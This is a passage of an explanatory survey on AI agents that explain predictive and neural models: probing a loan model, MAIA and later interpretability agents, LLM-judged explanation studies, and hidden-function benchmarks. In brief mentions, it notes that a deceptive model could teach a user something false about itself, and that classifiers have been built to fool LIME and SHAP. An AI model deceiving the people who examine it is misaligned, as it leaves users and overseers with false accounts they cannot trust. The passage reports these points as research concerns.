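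The hypotheses in step 2 come largely from background knowledge. *Context-Aware Testing* (2024) describes SMART, a system in which a language model proposes where a tabular model is likely to fail and the system then tests those proposals. Feature names were important for finding failures. Background knowledge therefore narrows an otherwise enormous search. But background knowledge also led one-shot explainers to "correct" the signs in a backwards SHAP table, and an agent has some protection against this only if it runs the test.

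### A loan model with a hidden condition

Suppose a bank's model predicts a 0.10 probability of default for most applicants. It adds 0.60 when the applicant's debt ratio (debt payments as a share of income) is above 0.40 and they have been in their current job for under two years. Half of all applicants have been in their job for under two years, independently of their debt.

| Job tenure | Debt ratio up to 0.40 | Debt ratio above 0.40 |
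|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 years or more | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average over applicants | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The bottom row is the partial dependence curve for debt. It rises from 0.10 to 0.40, a value that the model never outputs. Someone explaining the model from this curve would say that a high debt ratio adds 30 percentage points to the risk. That is wrong for every applicant, because the effect is 60 points for half of them and zero for the other half.

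An agent that has drawn this curve might hypothesize that debt affects every applicant's score equally, or that whether it has any effect depends on another input. Under the first hypothesis, raising the debt ratio from 0.30 to 0.50 would add 0.30 to each applicant's score. The agent raises the ratio for a few applicants, finds changes of 0.60 and zero, and rejects the first hypothesis.

The agent could then use SHAP to look for the other feature. Suppose half of applicants have a debt ratio above 0.40. SHAP gives debt a value of 0.225 for a high-debt applicant with short tenure, but 0.075 for one with long tenure. If the model were a sum of separate functions of single features, two applicants with the same debt ratio would get the same value for debt, so the difference proves an interaction. Comparing the applicants with high and low values points to tenure. The agent shouldn't stop at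 the SHAP values, because changing only the debt ratio of a long-tenure applicant never changes the score, even though the 0.075 is calculated correctly.

Next the agent splits the curve by tenure. For long tenure it gets a flat line at 0.10, and for short tenure a jump from 0.10 to 0.70 somewhere around 0.40. To find the threshold more exactly, it writes a few lines of code that repeatedly halve the interval containing the jump:

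```python
low, high = 0.0, 1.0
for step in range(7):
    middle = (low + high) / 2
    if model(debt_ratio=middle, tenure=1) > 0.4:
        high = middle
    else:
        low = middle
```

The first query, at 0.5, returns 0.70, so the threshold lies below 0.5. The second, at 0.25, returns 0.10, so the threshold lies above 0.25. After seven halvings, the agent has narrowed the threshold to between about 0.398 and 0.406, an interval of width $1/2^7=1/128$, or about 0.008. An evenly spaced grid would need 127 queries for the same precision. The agent can search for the tenure limit in the same way, holding the debt ratio at 0.60 and starting from a range of 0 to 16 years. It has to reverse the test in the code, because the score is high below this limit and low above it. After seven halvings, it has located the two-year limit to within about six and a half weeks.

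Halving works here because the score jumps only once. If the score fell back to 0.10 for debt ratios between 0.80 and 0.90, none of the seven queries would land in that band, which is a good reason to draw the whole curve first.

The agent can now report that the model outputs 0.70 for applicants with a debt ratio above about 0.40 and less than about two years in their job, and 0.10 for everyone else. A loan officer can use this rule to predict any new applicant's score, which the partial dependence curve did not allow.

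### Three kinds of access

Query access, plus the records needed for the averages, was enough to find the loan rule. An agent with query access can find out what the model does with any input it thinks to try, but not which inputs are realistic. The classifiers built to fool LIME and SHAP took advantage of this limitation.

Training data fills part of this gap. The agent can check how many past applicants combined high debt with short tenure. If there were none, the rule would still be true of the model, but it would describe a region where the model had no examples to learn from. The agent can also calculate how many such applicants defaulted. If 30% did, the model's 0.70 is a poor estimate, even if the agent has described it accurately. An agent that had the data but couldn't query the model could describe only the records and would have to guess what the model had learned from them.

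An agent with access to a model's internals can read the numbers stored in it. In a decision tree these include the split points, so the agent could read the 0.40 threshold from the file instead of finding it by repeated halving. A neural network's weights are much harder to interpret, so the usual approach is to record the activity of its internal units as it processes an input, or to change that activity and observe the effect on the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes agents that use such methods as tools and choose among them according to the question. It adds that an agent using behaviour alone can't explain the internal mechanism, but that its explanations are still valuable if they let people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs.

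Barez similarly argues in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that an agent should choose the tool, because no single method is best for every problem. The paper is a research agenda, so the system does not exist yet. In the plan, a doctor would ask why a model had suggested a diagnosis, and the agent would turn the question into hypotheses about the model's internals. The doctor could then ask for a correction.

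An agent with access to a model's internals may not use them well. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to search inside the language model Gemma 2 9B. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break the first one's activity into simpler parts, had produced 131,072 candidate parts for each layer the agents searched. For each of 20 concepts, such as text in Portuguese, the agents had to find the part that best represented it. They wrote their own test texts, measured which parts became active, and decided when to stop.

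Kimi K3, the best agent at choosing parts that separated texts with the concept from other texts, did almost as well as an expert, scoring 92.91 out of 100 against 98.92. The researchers then amplified each chosen part to see whether it pushed the model's writing towards the concept. On this test the best agent, Grok 4.6, scored 31.47 against the expert's 57.75. The gap may partly reflect the agents' tools, which let them measure activity during the search but not try amplifying a part before submitting it. But Tan and colleagues also found that the agents frequently misread their own measurements.

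### MAIA, an early full system

In 2024 Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent. In MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, Rott Shaham contrasts MAIA with earlier automated methods, which label or visualise data in a single pass. According to MIT CSAIL's project page, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, MAIA keeps proposing hypotheses, running experiments and updating the hypotheses until it can answer the user's question.

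MAIA usually investigated what made one neuron active in an image-recognition network. A neuron outputs a number for each image, so explaining it is much like explaining a small predictive model. MAIA ran on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that has long been surpassed. GPT-4V received the documentation for a small code library and wrote Python programs that used it. One function ran the neuron on any image and highlighted the region that activated it. Another searched a large collection for the 15 photographs that activated it most. A third generated images from a description, and a fourth edited images on instruction. MAIA could also ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe what a set of images had in common, without giving it the current hypotheses, so that they wouldn't bias the description.

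MAIA often began with the 15 photographs, then generated images to test ideas it drew from them. In one investigation, it tested a neuron on an image of a pet wearing a bow tie and another of a child wearing one, to find out whether the setting mattered. MAIA could not have learned this from the photographs alone if they had shown bow ties on only one kind of wearer.

In a larger investigation, MAIA studied a network that classified four dog breeds. Each breed tended to appear against a particular background in the training images, but the pairings changed in the test images. MAIA experimented on 50 of the network's neurons and kept the 22 it judged to respond to a breed regardless of the background. A simple classifier using only those 22 got 83.7% of the test images right, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 75.7% for a classifier using 22 neurons picked by a standard statistical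 method. The statistical method reached 86.5% when it had images with balanced backgrounds, which MAIA did not use.

The MIT team also tested MAIA's descriptions of 300 neurons by using them to generate new images that should or should not activate each neuron. The descriptions predicted activity better than those from MILAN, a one-shot labelling system, and often as well as those from human experts with the same tools. For artificial neurons that responded to known concepts, human judges preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to the experts' in 53%.

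MAIA still needed supervision. It sometimes drew conclusions from too few images or favoured evidence that supported its existing hypothesis. The image tools also caused errors. For example, they could leave an object in place when asked to remove it. A better image generator improved the results. An agent that edits a table doesn't have this particular problem, because it can change a debt ratio from 0.30 to 0.50 and leave every other value the same.

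### What later agents changed

MAIA decided for itself when it had finished. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent, SAIA, whose conclusions are tested first. When SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of its language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) writes prompts for two sets of new images, one with the supposed attribute and one without. If the model under study doesn't score the two sets differently enough, SAIA investigates again, for up to ten rounds. It usually needs two to four. In one case SAIA concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. The model's scores on the new images contradicted this and suggested that it relied on a child playing with the bear.

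Li and colleagues also built ten models that each relied on two attributes. Five needed both, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, and five needed only one. SAIA found both attributes in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. A MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model never found both. Each group had only five models, but the difference between the groups makes sense. If SAIA wrongly concludes that only wood matters when the model needs both attributes, many of its wooden benches won't be on a beach and will get low scores, which exposes the mistake. If either attribute is enough, all the wooden benches score high and the others score low unless they are on a beach, so the test doesn't reveal that the explanation is incomplete.

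*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, which investigates parts of language models and keeps several hypotheses about each part until the end. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 texts that should activate the part and 12 similar ones that should not, then ranks the hypotheses on seven fixed measures. It stops after a set number of rounds, or earlier if the leading hypothesis is stable and no new counterexamples appear. If different hypotheses do about equally well, it reports all of them. One part had a one-shot label about technology and troubleshooting, but InterpAgent found that it responded to informal French.

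Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a refined hypothesis beat the one-shot label for 64% of parts with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence for refinement than they look, because up to four refined hypotheses were compared with a single one-shot label. If all five were equally good, a refined one would come first 80% of the time by chance. The French example is better evidence because all four refined hypotheses ranked above the original label.

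SAIA and InterpAgent both use fixed procedures inside the loop, so the agent can choose hypotheses but not how to grade them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) leaves more to its agent, which is based on Claude Opus 4.1. It reads its latest results, states three to five hypotheses, and proposes the next experiments with a reason for each. The run ends when the agent returns a final hypothesis without requesting another experiment. HYVE, the agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), tests its hypotheses about each component before it sees the list of standard labels, so that the labels don't limit what it considers.

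Cost still limits where people use such agents. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) recommends a MAIA-style agent for naming the concepts that a classifier uses, but only after the paper's method has cut thousands of candidates to a few dozen, and it still recommends that a person check the names. A correctly named concept can still be a bad reason for a prediction if it just happens to accompany the right answer in the training data.

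### Why data-science agents rarely do this

These agents mostly study image models or the insides of language models. The many agents built for data science seem not to do the same for tabular models, although they already write Python and train classifiers. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 45 systems and assigned only six to the stage of interpretation and explanation. Those six concentrated on exploring data and telling a story with charts, and had no mechanism for explaining a model, not even feature attribution.

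As an example of what a complete agent could do, Rahman and colleagues imagine one that builds a fraud detector for a bank and then runs SHAP or LIME to explain why the detector flagged a transaction. The agent chooses the data, the features and the model, but a fixed method produces the explanation. The survey classifies systems by what their designers built them for, and an agent that can train a classifier could presumably also query it if someone asked. The survey covers work up to 2025, so newer systems may do more.

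### Letting the model explain itself in conversation

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) uses "agentic" in a different sense. It proposes that the model under study, itself a language model, should teach the user about itself over many turns, taking the initiative instead of only answering questions. The model would keep track of what the user knows and misunderstands, while the user gradually learned to anticipate the model.

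Their examples are hypothetical. In one, a chess-playing language model infers that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and sets puzzles that gradually introduce a strategy no human has used. To measure whether the teaching worked, Kim and colleagues suggest a form of simulatability. Let $x$ be an input, $y$ the model's output and $c=f(x,y)$ some property of interest, such as whether the model refuses to answer. The user predicts $c$ for new inputs, and the score is the fraction of correct predictions.

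The proposal applies to a loan decision only when a language model makes it, because a decision tree can't hold a conversation. Even then, the model's answer may be wrong. Kim and colleagues accept that models have little ability to explain their own behavior, which fits the finding of AlMarri and colleagues that small language models often misdescribed the effects of features on their own predictions. Kim and colleagues hope that the user and model can work out the explanation together, with the user asking what the model would output for some hypothetical input. But the user could run the model on that input instead, and would then be following the agent's loop, with a person choosing the queries.

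The approach also depends on the model's cooperation, since a deceptive model could teach the user something false. And a conversation can miss important behaviour that neither side happens to raise. Kim and colleagues therefore think that methods which inspect a model's internals may suit high-stakes uses better. They suggest that conversation could still help there if researchers altered the model's internals while questioning it and looked for contradictions between its answers and what they observed.

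An explanation developed in conversation with a user is harder to evaluate than one from an agent that runs experiments. The user's replies shape the explanation, so two people will get different ones, which makes it difficult to compare methods or repeat a result. Language models could stand in for users during development, but the aim is to teach people, and testing whether they have learned is slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end for others to examine. A colleague could check the 0.40 threshold by rerunning seven queries, but would have to question the model again to check the summary.

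## Do the extra analyses give people a better explanation?

An agent can run far more analyses than a user would want to read, and the user sees only its final explanation. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether that explanation improves as the agent runs more analyses. Their agent wrote advice for rice farmers and revised it ten times, and crop scientists scored every version.

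### Eleven versions of the same advice

The data came from one farm in Fukushima, Japan, with 28 fields and four varieties of rice. There are 66 records, each covering one field in one year from 2021 to 2023, because some fields lack data for some years. Each record has 37 features: seven for the soil, ten for farming practices, and twenty for the weather (five measurements in each of four growth periods). The yields are estimates that a neural network made from drone images.

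The predictive model was a random forest of 100 trees. Forests trained on all but one of the 66 records, each used to predict the yield of the record left out, accounted for about 75% of the variation ($R^2=0.749$). The final forest reached an $R^2$ of 0.962 on its own training records, a sign of some overfitting. The 0.749 may also be too high, because at least 22 of the fields appear in more than one year, so the training records usually included the same field in another year.

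Yamaguchi and colleagues then computed SHAP values for every record and plotted the 20 most influential features. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model that Anthropic has since surpassed, received an image of this plot and a list of the variables, and wrote the first advice. This was Round 0. Each of Rounds 1 to 10 had three steps:

1. Claude looked for gaps in its previous advice and wrote Python code for figures or statistics that might fill them.
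2. The code ran on the farm's records, and the results went into a PDF.
3. Claude read the PDF alongside the SHAP plot and rewrote the advice, using both the new and the original information.

Claude chose the analyses but could not choose when to stop. It began with correlations and charts, added estimates of return on investment in Round 4, and was simulating financial risk by Round 8. In Round 9 it considered whether the growing complexity helped farmers at all, and one more round followed. By the end it had produced 93 figures, including the SHAP plot.

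Twelve crop scientists with doctorates and 14 LLM judges scored all eleven versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria. They saw the versions in random order and did not know which round each came from. The scientists' average rose 33%, from 3.68 in Round 0 to 4.91 in Round 3, then fell below its starting level to 2.64 in Round 10. The LLM judges' average rose 30%, from 4.78 in Round 0 to 6.21 in Round 4, then fell to 5.18 in Round 10, which was still above its starting level.

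| Criterion | Trend in the scientists' scores | Scientists' best round | LLM judges' best round | LLM judges' average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Rise, then fall | 2 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 1.63 |
| Clarity | Rise, then fall | 4 | 3 | 2.27 |
| Practicality | Rise, then fall | 2 and 3 | 4 | 2.06 |
| Contextual relevance | Rise, then fall | 3 | 2 and 4 | 1.42 |
| Crop science credibility | Rise, then fall | 3 | 2 and 4 | 2.08 |
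| Conciseness | Fall | 1 and 3 | 0 | 1.62 |
| Cost consideration | Rise | 7 and 8 | 9 | 1.53 |

Of the qualities the scientists scored, specificity improved most, by 2.17 points. The advice on early-season temperature shows why. In Round 0, Claude recommended suitable varieties and shallow flooding in hot periods, without any numbers. In Round 3, it told farmers to watch for daily maximum temperatures above 25°C in the first 40 days after transplanting, and to keep the water 3 to 5 cm deep in cool periods. It also advised putting up windbreaks or covers if the maximum stayed below 22°C for more than five days in a row.

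The scores scientists gave for conciseness fell from a high of 4.83 in Rounds 1 and 3 to 2.33 in Round 10. Their scores for cost consideration kept rising until the late rounds, although the data contained no prices or costs. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite this as evidence that the agent could not recognise when its reasoning had no basis.

### Better advice is not a more faithful explanation

The scores show how useful and credible the advice seemed to experts, but none of the seven criteria measured whether the advice matched the random forest.

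The extra analyses were also mostly about the farm's records. For example, a chart showing higher yields where early-season temperatures were above 25°C describes the data. Finding out whether the random forest uses such a threshold would require running it at different temperatures, and finding out whether warmer water or a windbreak increases the harvest would require a field trial. Partial dependence, which Claude introduced in Round 4, does require some fitted model, but the three-step procedure never required Claude to test its advice against the original random forest.

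Some of the numbers in the Round 3 advice cannot have come from the data either. The 37 features do not include water depth, and the temperatures are averages over whole growth periods, so they cannot show the effect of five cold days in a row. Claude had no web search, so these numbers probably came from its background knowledge. Ungrounded reasoning was therefore already present in the version that the scientists liked best, although Yamaguchi and colleagues describe it as a problem of the later rounds. It probably helped that version's score for specificity.

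It is hard to credit the analyses with the improvement between Rounds 0 and 3, because Claude received new results but also had three chances to rewrite its advice. The experiment did not include a version in which Claude rewrote the advice three times without running any code. It also had only one run, with one language model on one farm. The scientists clearly preferred this run's Round 3 text to its Round 10 text, but a second run might have peaked in Round 1 or Round 6.

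One run is still enough to show that more analysis doesn't always help, but it is too little evidence for a rule of stopping after three or four rounds. Yamaguchi and colleagues nevertheless recommend early stopping as a design principle. They acknowledge that the pattern needs testing on other crops and with other language models, and that farmers should judge the advice.

### Is this a bias-variance trade-off?

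Yamaguchi and colleagues expected the rise and fall, by analogy with the bias-variance trade-off in machine learning. Let $f(x)$ be the true value at input $x$, and $\hat f(x)$ the prediction of a model trained on a random sample of data. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f(x)-f(x))^2\bigr]=\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\bigr)^2+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f(x)-\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)])^2\bigr].$$

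The first term is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging over many training samples. The second is the variance, which measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. A very simple model tends to have high bias and a very flexible one high variance, so the total error is often lowest for a model of intermediate flexibility.

In the analogy, the vague advice of the early rounds has high bias, and the long, speculative advice of the later rounds has high variance. The comparison to bias works reasonably well, but the comparison to variance doesn't, because variance is a difference between repeated runs and there was only one. If Claude made unsupported economic claims in every run, the fault would be closer to bias. Repeating the whole process twenty times from the same SHAP plot would test the analogy by showing whether the advice varies more between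 runs in Round 10 than in Round 3.

Another, simpler explanation is that the prompt told Claude to combine new material with old in every round, and the conversation kept all the earlier material. Advice written this way will tend to get longer, and both groups' scores for conciseness did fall. The analogy may still be a useful reminder that an explanation can have too much detail as well as too little, but the experiment doesn't show that the two problems have the same mathematics.

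### Adding background information

An agent can also spend its extra effort on reading. In *Enhancing ML Explainability with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Miyaji and Corrêa built a system of five agents to explain an XGBoost model's predictions on the Adult dataset, US census records used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. The model's accuracy was 83.1%. One agent planned the research, a second searched the web, and a third searched a collection of papers on machine learning, explanation methods and the Adult dataset. A fourth summarised what they found. The fifth combined the summary with SHAP or LIME results to write the explanation, and none of the agents ran tests on the model.

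The experiment covered 100 predictions. OpenAI's o3-mini, an older language model, wrote the explanations and also scored them from 1 to 5.

| Information given to the writer | Soundness | Fluency | Completeness | Context awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP or LIME results | 4.96 | 4.98 | 4.99 | 4.64 |
| Results and papers | 4.94 | 4.99 | 4.98 | 4.86 |
| Results, papers and web search | 4.97 | 4.99 | 4.99 | 4.96 |

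The 7% improvement in context awareness was statistically significant, and there was almost no room for improvement on the other criteria. But an explanation earned full marks for context awareness if it gave a possible cause for a feature's contribution, whether or not that cause was correct. A wrong cause lowered the soundness score only if o3-mini noticed the error. A web page may correctly explain why education tends to raise incomes without showing how XGBoost uses education, or whether it relies on a related feature such as occupation instead.

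The richer explanations, which Miyaji and Corrêa call "causally grounded", are based on texts about the subject. This helps a reader who doesn't know why education might matter, but the explanations are no better grounded in the predictive model than the SHAP and LIME results were.

### Do LLM judges agree with people?

Both studies compared LLM judges with people, because expert ratings are slow and expensive to collect. In the Adult study, a single expert in machine learning scored explanations on the same criteria. The expert's scores had an average Pearson correlation of 0.825 with o3-mini's, and an average rank correlation of 0.791. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was lower at 0.583. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, then

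$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

A kappa of 0.583 means that agreement between the scores was 58% of the way from chance to perfect. Miyaji and Corrêa conclude that LLM judges are reliable enough for large-scale use, but one expert and one dataset are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

A high correlation can also hide a large difference in the scores themselves, as the rice study shows. The average scores of the crop scientists and the LLM judges had a Pearson correlation of 0.72 across the eleven rounds. However, the LLM judges' scores were 1.80 points higher on average. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore also calculated Lin's concordance coefficient,

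$$\rho_c=\frac{2rs_xs_y}{s_x^2+s_y^2+(\bar x-\bar y)^2},$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation, $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are their means. The gap between the means enlarges the denominator, and the coefficient came to only 0.12.

The LLM judges were more useful for ranking the rounds. On each criterion and on the average, the round they scored highest was at most one round away from the scientists' highest-scoring round. Rank correlations ranged from 0.58 for clarity to 0.90 for crop science credibility, but these estimates are imprecise because there were only eleven rounds. For the average score, the correlation was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.94. The LLM judges also got an important comparison wrong. They scored the final version (Round 10) 0.40 points above the original (Round 0), while the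 scientists scored it 1.04 points below.

The judges varied widely. Gemini 3.0 Pro came within one round of the scientists' best on seven of the eight measures, which include the average, while Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, did so on only one. This is a single case, but it is a reason for caution about the Adult study, where o3-mini also scored its own explanations.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest having experts score a small pilot, keeping only the LLM judges that pick the round the experts scored highest, and excluding any judge related to the language model that wrote the text. The remaining judges would decide when to stop, and an expert would check the chosen version. This is a sensible way to save experts' time, but Yamaguchi and colleagues have not tested it on a new run. It would also still select advice that experts like, whether or not the advice describes the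 predictive model.

### Letting people ask their own questions

A conversation can avoid some of the unwanted detail, because the user decides what to ask next. *ECHO* (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025) presents a chatbot that answers questions about predictive models for tabular data. The chatbot can run the model, search its source code, write code to query the dataset, and use any explanation methods that a developer has added, such as SHAP. It first proposes a plan that lists the tools it will use, and the user can edit this plan. After running the plan, it shows the intermediate results as well as the answer.

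Vanbrabant and colleagues tried the system, using GPT-4o mini, on a film recommender, a decision tree for heart disease and a neural network for student grades. They left the plans unedited to see how the system would do without help. When they asked why a patient was at risk of heart disease, three copies of GPT-4o mini each proposed a plan with a plausible justification. Only one would have led to a correct answer, and the system chose it.

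In the same conversation, the chatbot had the full structure of the decision tree but did not work out from it that a change in blood pressure would alter the prediction. When the researchers asked what would happen if the patient's blood pressure rose to 110, it ran the tree on the new input instead of reasoning from the structure, and the prediction changed to no risk, with 93% certainty.

In the student example, the neural network's prediction went against the pattern in the data. Every student in the dataset with intermediate grades of 11 or more had passed, but the researchers constructed a student with such grades whom the network predicted would fail. The chatbot ran LIME and SHAP on the network, combined their results into an answer, and warned that the network's certainty was low. A chatbot that only searched the records would have found no reason for the prediction.

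These demonstrations by the system's developers show what the tools can do, but they don't measure what users learn from them. The evidence on users comes from other systems. Vanbrabant and colleagues cite a study by Martens and colleagues in which narratives based on SHAP helped a general audience answer comprehension questions significantly more often than SHAP values alone. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) tested EMCEE, a chatbot that answers questions about a finished explanation, with 60 people. Its users did better than a control group on comprehension, acceptance, trust and collaboration.

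Both results suggest that people can understand the same explanation better when somebody puts it into words or answers their questions about it. Neither result separately measures the benefit of running new analyses. Comprehension and trust also need to be considered separately, because greater trust helps the user only if the explanation is trustworthy.

### A biological story about a cancer model

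In the rice study, the agent had little need to consult the predictive model. The agent in *Contextual Invertible World Models* (Baker, Rafferty and Wang, 2026) did run the model, but its explanation went well beyond the results. The model, a random forest, predicts how strongly colorectal cancer cells respond to fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug. It was trained on only 83 cell lines (populations of cancer cells grown in a laboratory).

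An early version of the paper describes the forest's inputs. Six yes/no features record mutations in well-known cancer genes, and another records a marker of faulty DNA repair. Fifteen more features are combinations that summarise the activity of 19,177 genes, and they have no biological names. The forest predicts the logarithm of the drug concentration needed to halve the cells' activity, so a lower value means the drug works better.

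The agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had two parts. One simulated repairing a gene by switching off its mutation feature and rerunning the forest. Repairing APC, a gene often mutated in colorectal cancer, lowered the prediction by an average of 0.0566 on the natural-log scale, which means a concentration about 5.5% lower. The other part was instructed to relate the results to established biology, using pathways named in its prompt. Its explanation was that repairing APC restores normal regulation of the Wnt pathway, a system of signals that controls cell growth, and so makes the cells more likely to die when treated.

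For the cell lines that responded most, SHAP instead attributed the largest contributions to the unnamed combinations of gene activity. Baker and colleagues see this as a weakness of SHAP. They say that SHAP identifies what drives a prediction, while the agent explains why. But the forest has no representation of the Wnt pathway or of cell death. It has a column for APC, and switching that column would have had the same result if it had been labelled "Gene 3". The explanation involving Wnt may be good biology, but it is a claim about cells, not about the forest. A faithful explanation of the forest would be that its predictions depend mainly on unnamed patterns of gene activity and that APC has a small effect.

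The same problem affects the explanation of cases where the prediction did not change. In 30% of the cell lines with an APC mutation, repairing the gene had no effect on the prediction. Baker and colleagues call this "contextual resistance" and suggest that other mutations are responsible. But a random forest can also produce this result when a cell line's path through each tree never reaches a split on APC. Inspecting the paths would show which splits were involved, but not whether real cells behave the same way.

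The forest's low accuracy makes the biological interpretation even less secure. In the early version, the correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.504. In the latest version, which keeps test data out of the step that summarises gene activity, it is 0.268, so the predictions account for only about 7% of the variation. The agent's explanation in the latest version includes a "KRAS Shield" and a "PIK3CA Paradox", named after two other cancer genes. The paradox is based on a shift of 0.0085, which is less than 1% in drug concentration if the scale is the same.

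Baker and colleagues also report that the forest separated patients with better and worse survival ($p=0.023$), and present this as clinical validation. However, the 200 patients were synthetic, and the researchers had generated their survival times with a formula that used two of the forest's inputs, APC and the DNA-repair marker. The test could therefore show that the forest's scores were related to this formula, but it could not confirm the agent's account of how real tumours respond.

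## How often are agents right when the true answer is known?

Nobody could check whether the agent's explanation of the cancer model was right, because nobody knew what rule the random forest had learned. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a rule. They choose the rule, build or train a model that follows it, hide the rule from the explainer, and see how much of it the explainer recovers.

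Suppose the planted rule is the loan model's, which adds 0.60 to the risk only when an applicant has both a high debt ratio and a short job tenure. The explanation "High debt adds 0.30 to the risk" is then wrong, even if it sounds sensible to an expert. Researchers can compare an explanation with the rule directly, or use it to predict the model's outputs on new inputs and count the errors. The second method is stricter. For example, an explanation that names both features but puts the debt threshold at 0.60 instead of 0.40 passes a comparison of features, but it gives the wrong score for every short-tenure applicant with a debt ratio between those values.

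The weakness of these tests is that a person has to write the rule, so the rule is always fairly short. A forest trained on real records may not follow any such rule. A high score therefore shows only that an agent can find a simple rule when one exists. A low score is more informative, because real models are unlikely to be easier to explain.

### Hidden functions

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of this kind, made up of 2,275 hidden functions. A thousand are numeric functions, such as a straight line or a sine wave. The researchers made some of these harder by adding noise, combining two functions, training a small neural network to imitate the function, or overwriting its output in one interval with unrelated values. Another thousand change strings, for example by reversing a word and then replacing a letter. The last 275 depend on the meanings of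 words, and a small language model, Vicuna-13B, computes their outputs from instructions. Some of these score how closely a word relates to a hidden concept, such as road transport. Others return a fact, such as a country's capital, sometimes with an exception, such as for every country in Asia.

For the functions on word meanings, Schwettmann and colleagues compared three methods. A one-shot explainer received the outputs for ten ready-made inputs, two related to the function and eight unrelated. An agent started without examples and chose its own inputs. In the third method, the agent started with the ready-made examples and could then test more inputs. On the numeric and string functions, they tested only the agent that started without examples.

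The scoring also varied. For a numeric function $f$, the agent had to write code $g$ whose error

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]}$$

was below 0.1 for inputs from −128 to 128. For strings, the code had to give exactly the right output on test inputs. To score descriptions in words, a version of Vicuna trained for the purpose read the description and picked which of three examples it fitted, so a useless description would still succeed a third of the time.

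| Hidden function | What was scored | Condition | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Code | Agent chooses inputs | 12% | 33% |
| Strings | Code | Agent chooses inputs | 13% | 23% |
| Strings | Description | Agent chooses inputs | 66% | 82% |
| Related to a concept | Description | Given examples | 81% | 89% |
| Related to a concept | Description | Agent chooses inputs | 39% | 56% |
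| Related to a concept | Description | Agent starts from examples | 88% | 89% |
| Factual relation | Description | Given examples | 64% | 74% |
| Factual relation | Description | Agent chooses inputs | 37% | 78% |
| Factual relation | Description | Agent starts from examples | 68% | 92% |

In 2023, the best agent, GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Current language models are far stronger, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

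On hidden concepts, the one-shot explainer beat the agent by a wide margin, but its ready-made examples included two words that the researchers already knew to be relevant, whereas the agent had to find such words itself. The agent tended to begin with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which are uninformative if the concept is arachnids or *The New York Times*. A fairer way to measure what experiments add is to compare results from the examples alone with results from the examples plus further queries. For GPT-4, the further queries added 18 points on factual relations and nothing on concepts, where two good examples were usually enough.

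When agents were wrong, they had typically described what a function did in general but missed a small region where it did something else. Better search would have caught many of these errors. The shortest bounded intervals that the researchers overwrote were 5 units wide, so about fifty evenly spaced inputs would have been sure to land in one, and the agent could submit many inputs in a single call. The scoring also penalized this failure only lightly. When a factual relation had an exception, only two of the test examples came from it, so a description that omitted the exception could still fit all the others.

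One published transcript shows a different problem. The hidden function stayed near 9.7, dropped steeply around $x=5.7$, and then stayed near 0.7. GPT-4 tested the extremes, saw that the output fell somewhere in the middle, and ran every whole number from −50 to 50, which was a good plan. The results included 8.05 at $x=5$ and 1.23 at $x=7$, but GPT-4 reported that the drop happened between −6 and 0. The two functions agree over most of the range, so the error of GPT-4's code is only about 0.04 by the formula above, and the answer would count as a success. If the function had been a credit model and $x$ the applicant's margin over some limit, the threshold would have been the main thing people wanted to know.

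The results on strings show the same leniency. GPT-4's descriptions passed 82% of the time, while its code for the same functions passed 23%. A description can be good enough to pick the right example out of three but not to reproduce the function's output. *CodeARC* (2025) therefore requires code throughout. Its agents query 1,114 hidden Python functions and must write programs that match them. When a submitted program is wrong, a checker returns an input on which the program fails.

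### Models that explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all

FIND's numeric functions have a single input, whereas a predictive model usually has many. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) came closer to the tabular case by training 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to answer yes or no from ten named fields. One set of copies decided whether to buy a car, another whether to watch a film, and a third whether a request broke a policy. Five fields had two possible values, such as new or used, and five were numbers, such as price.

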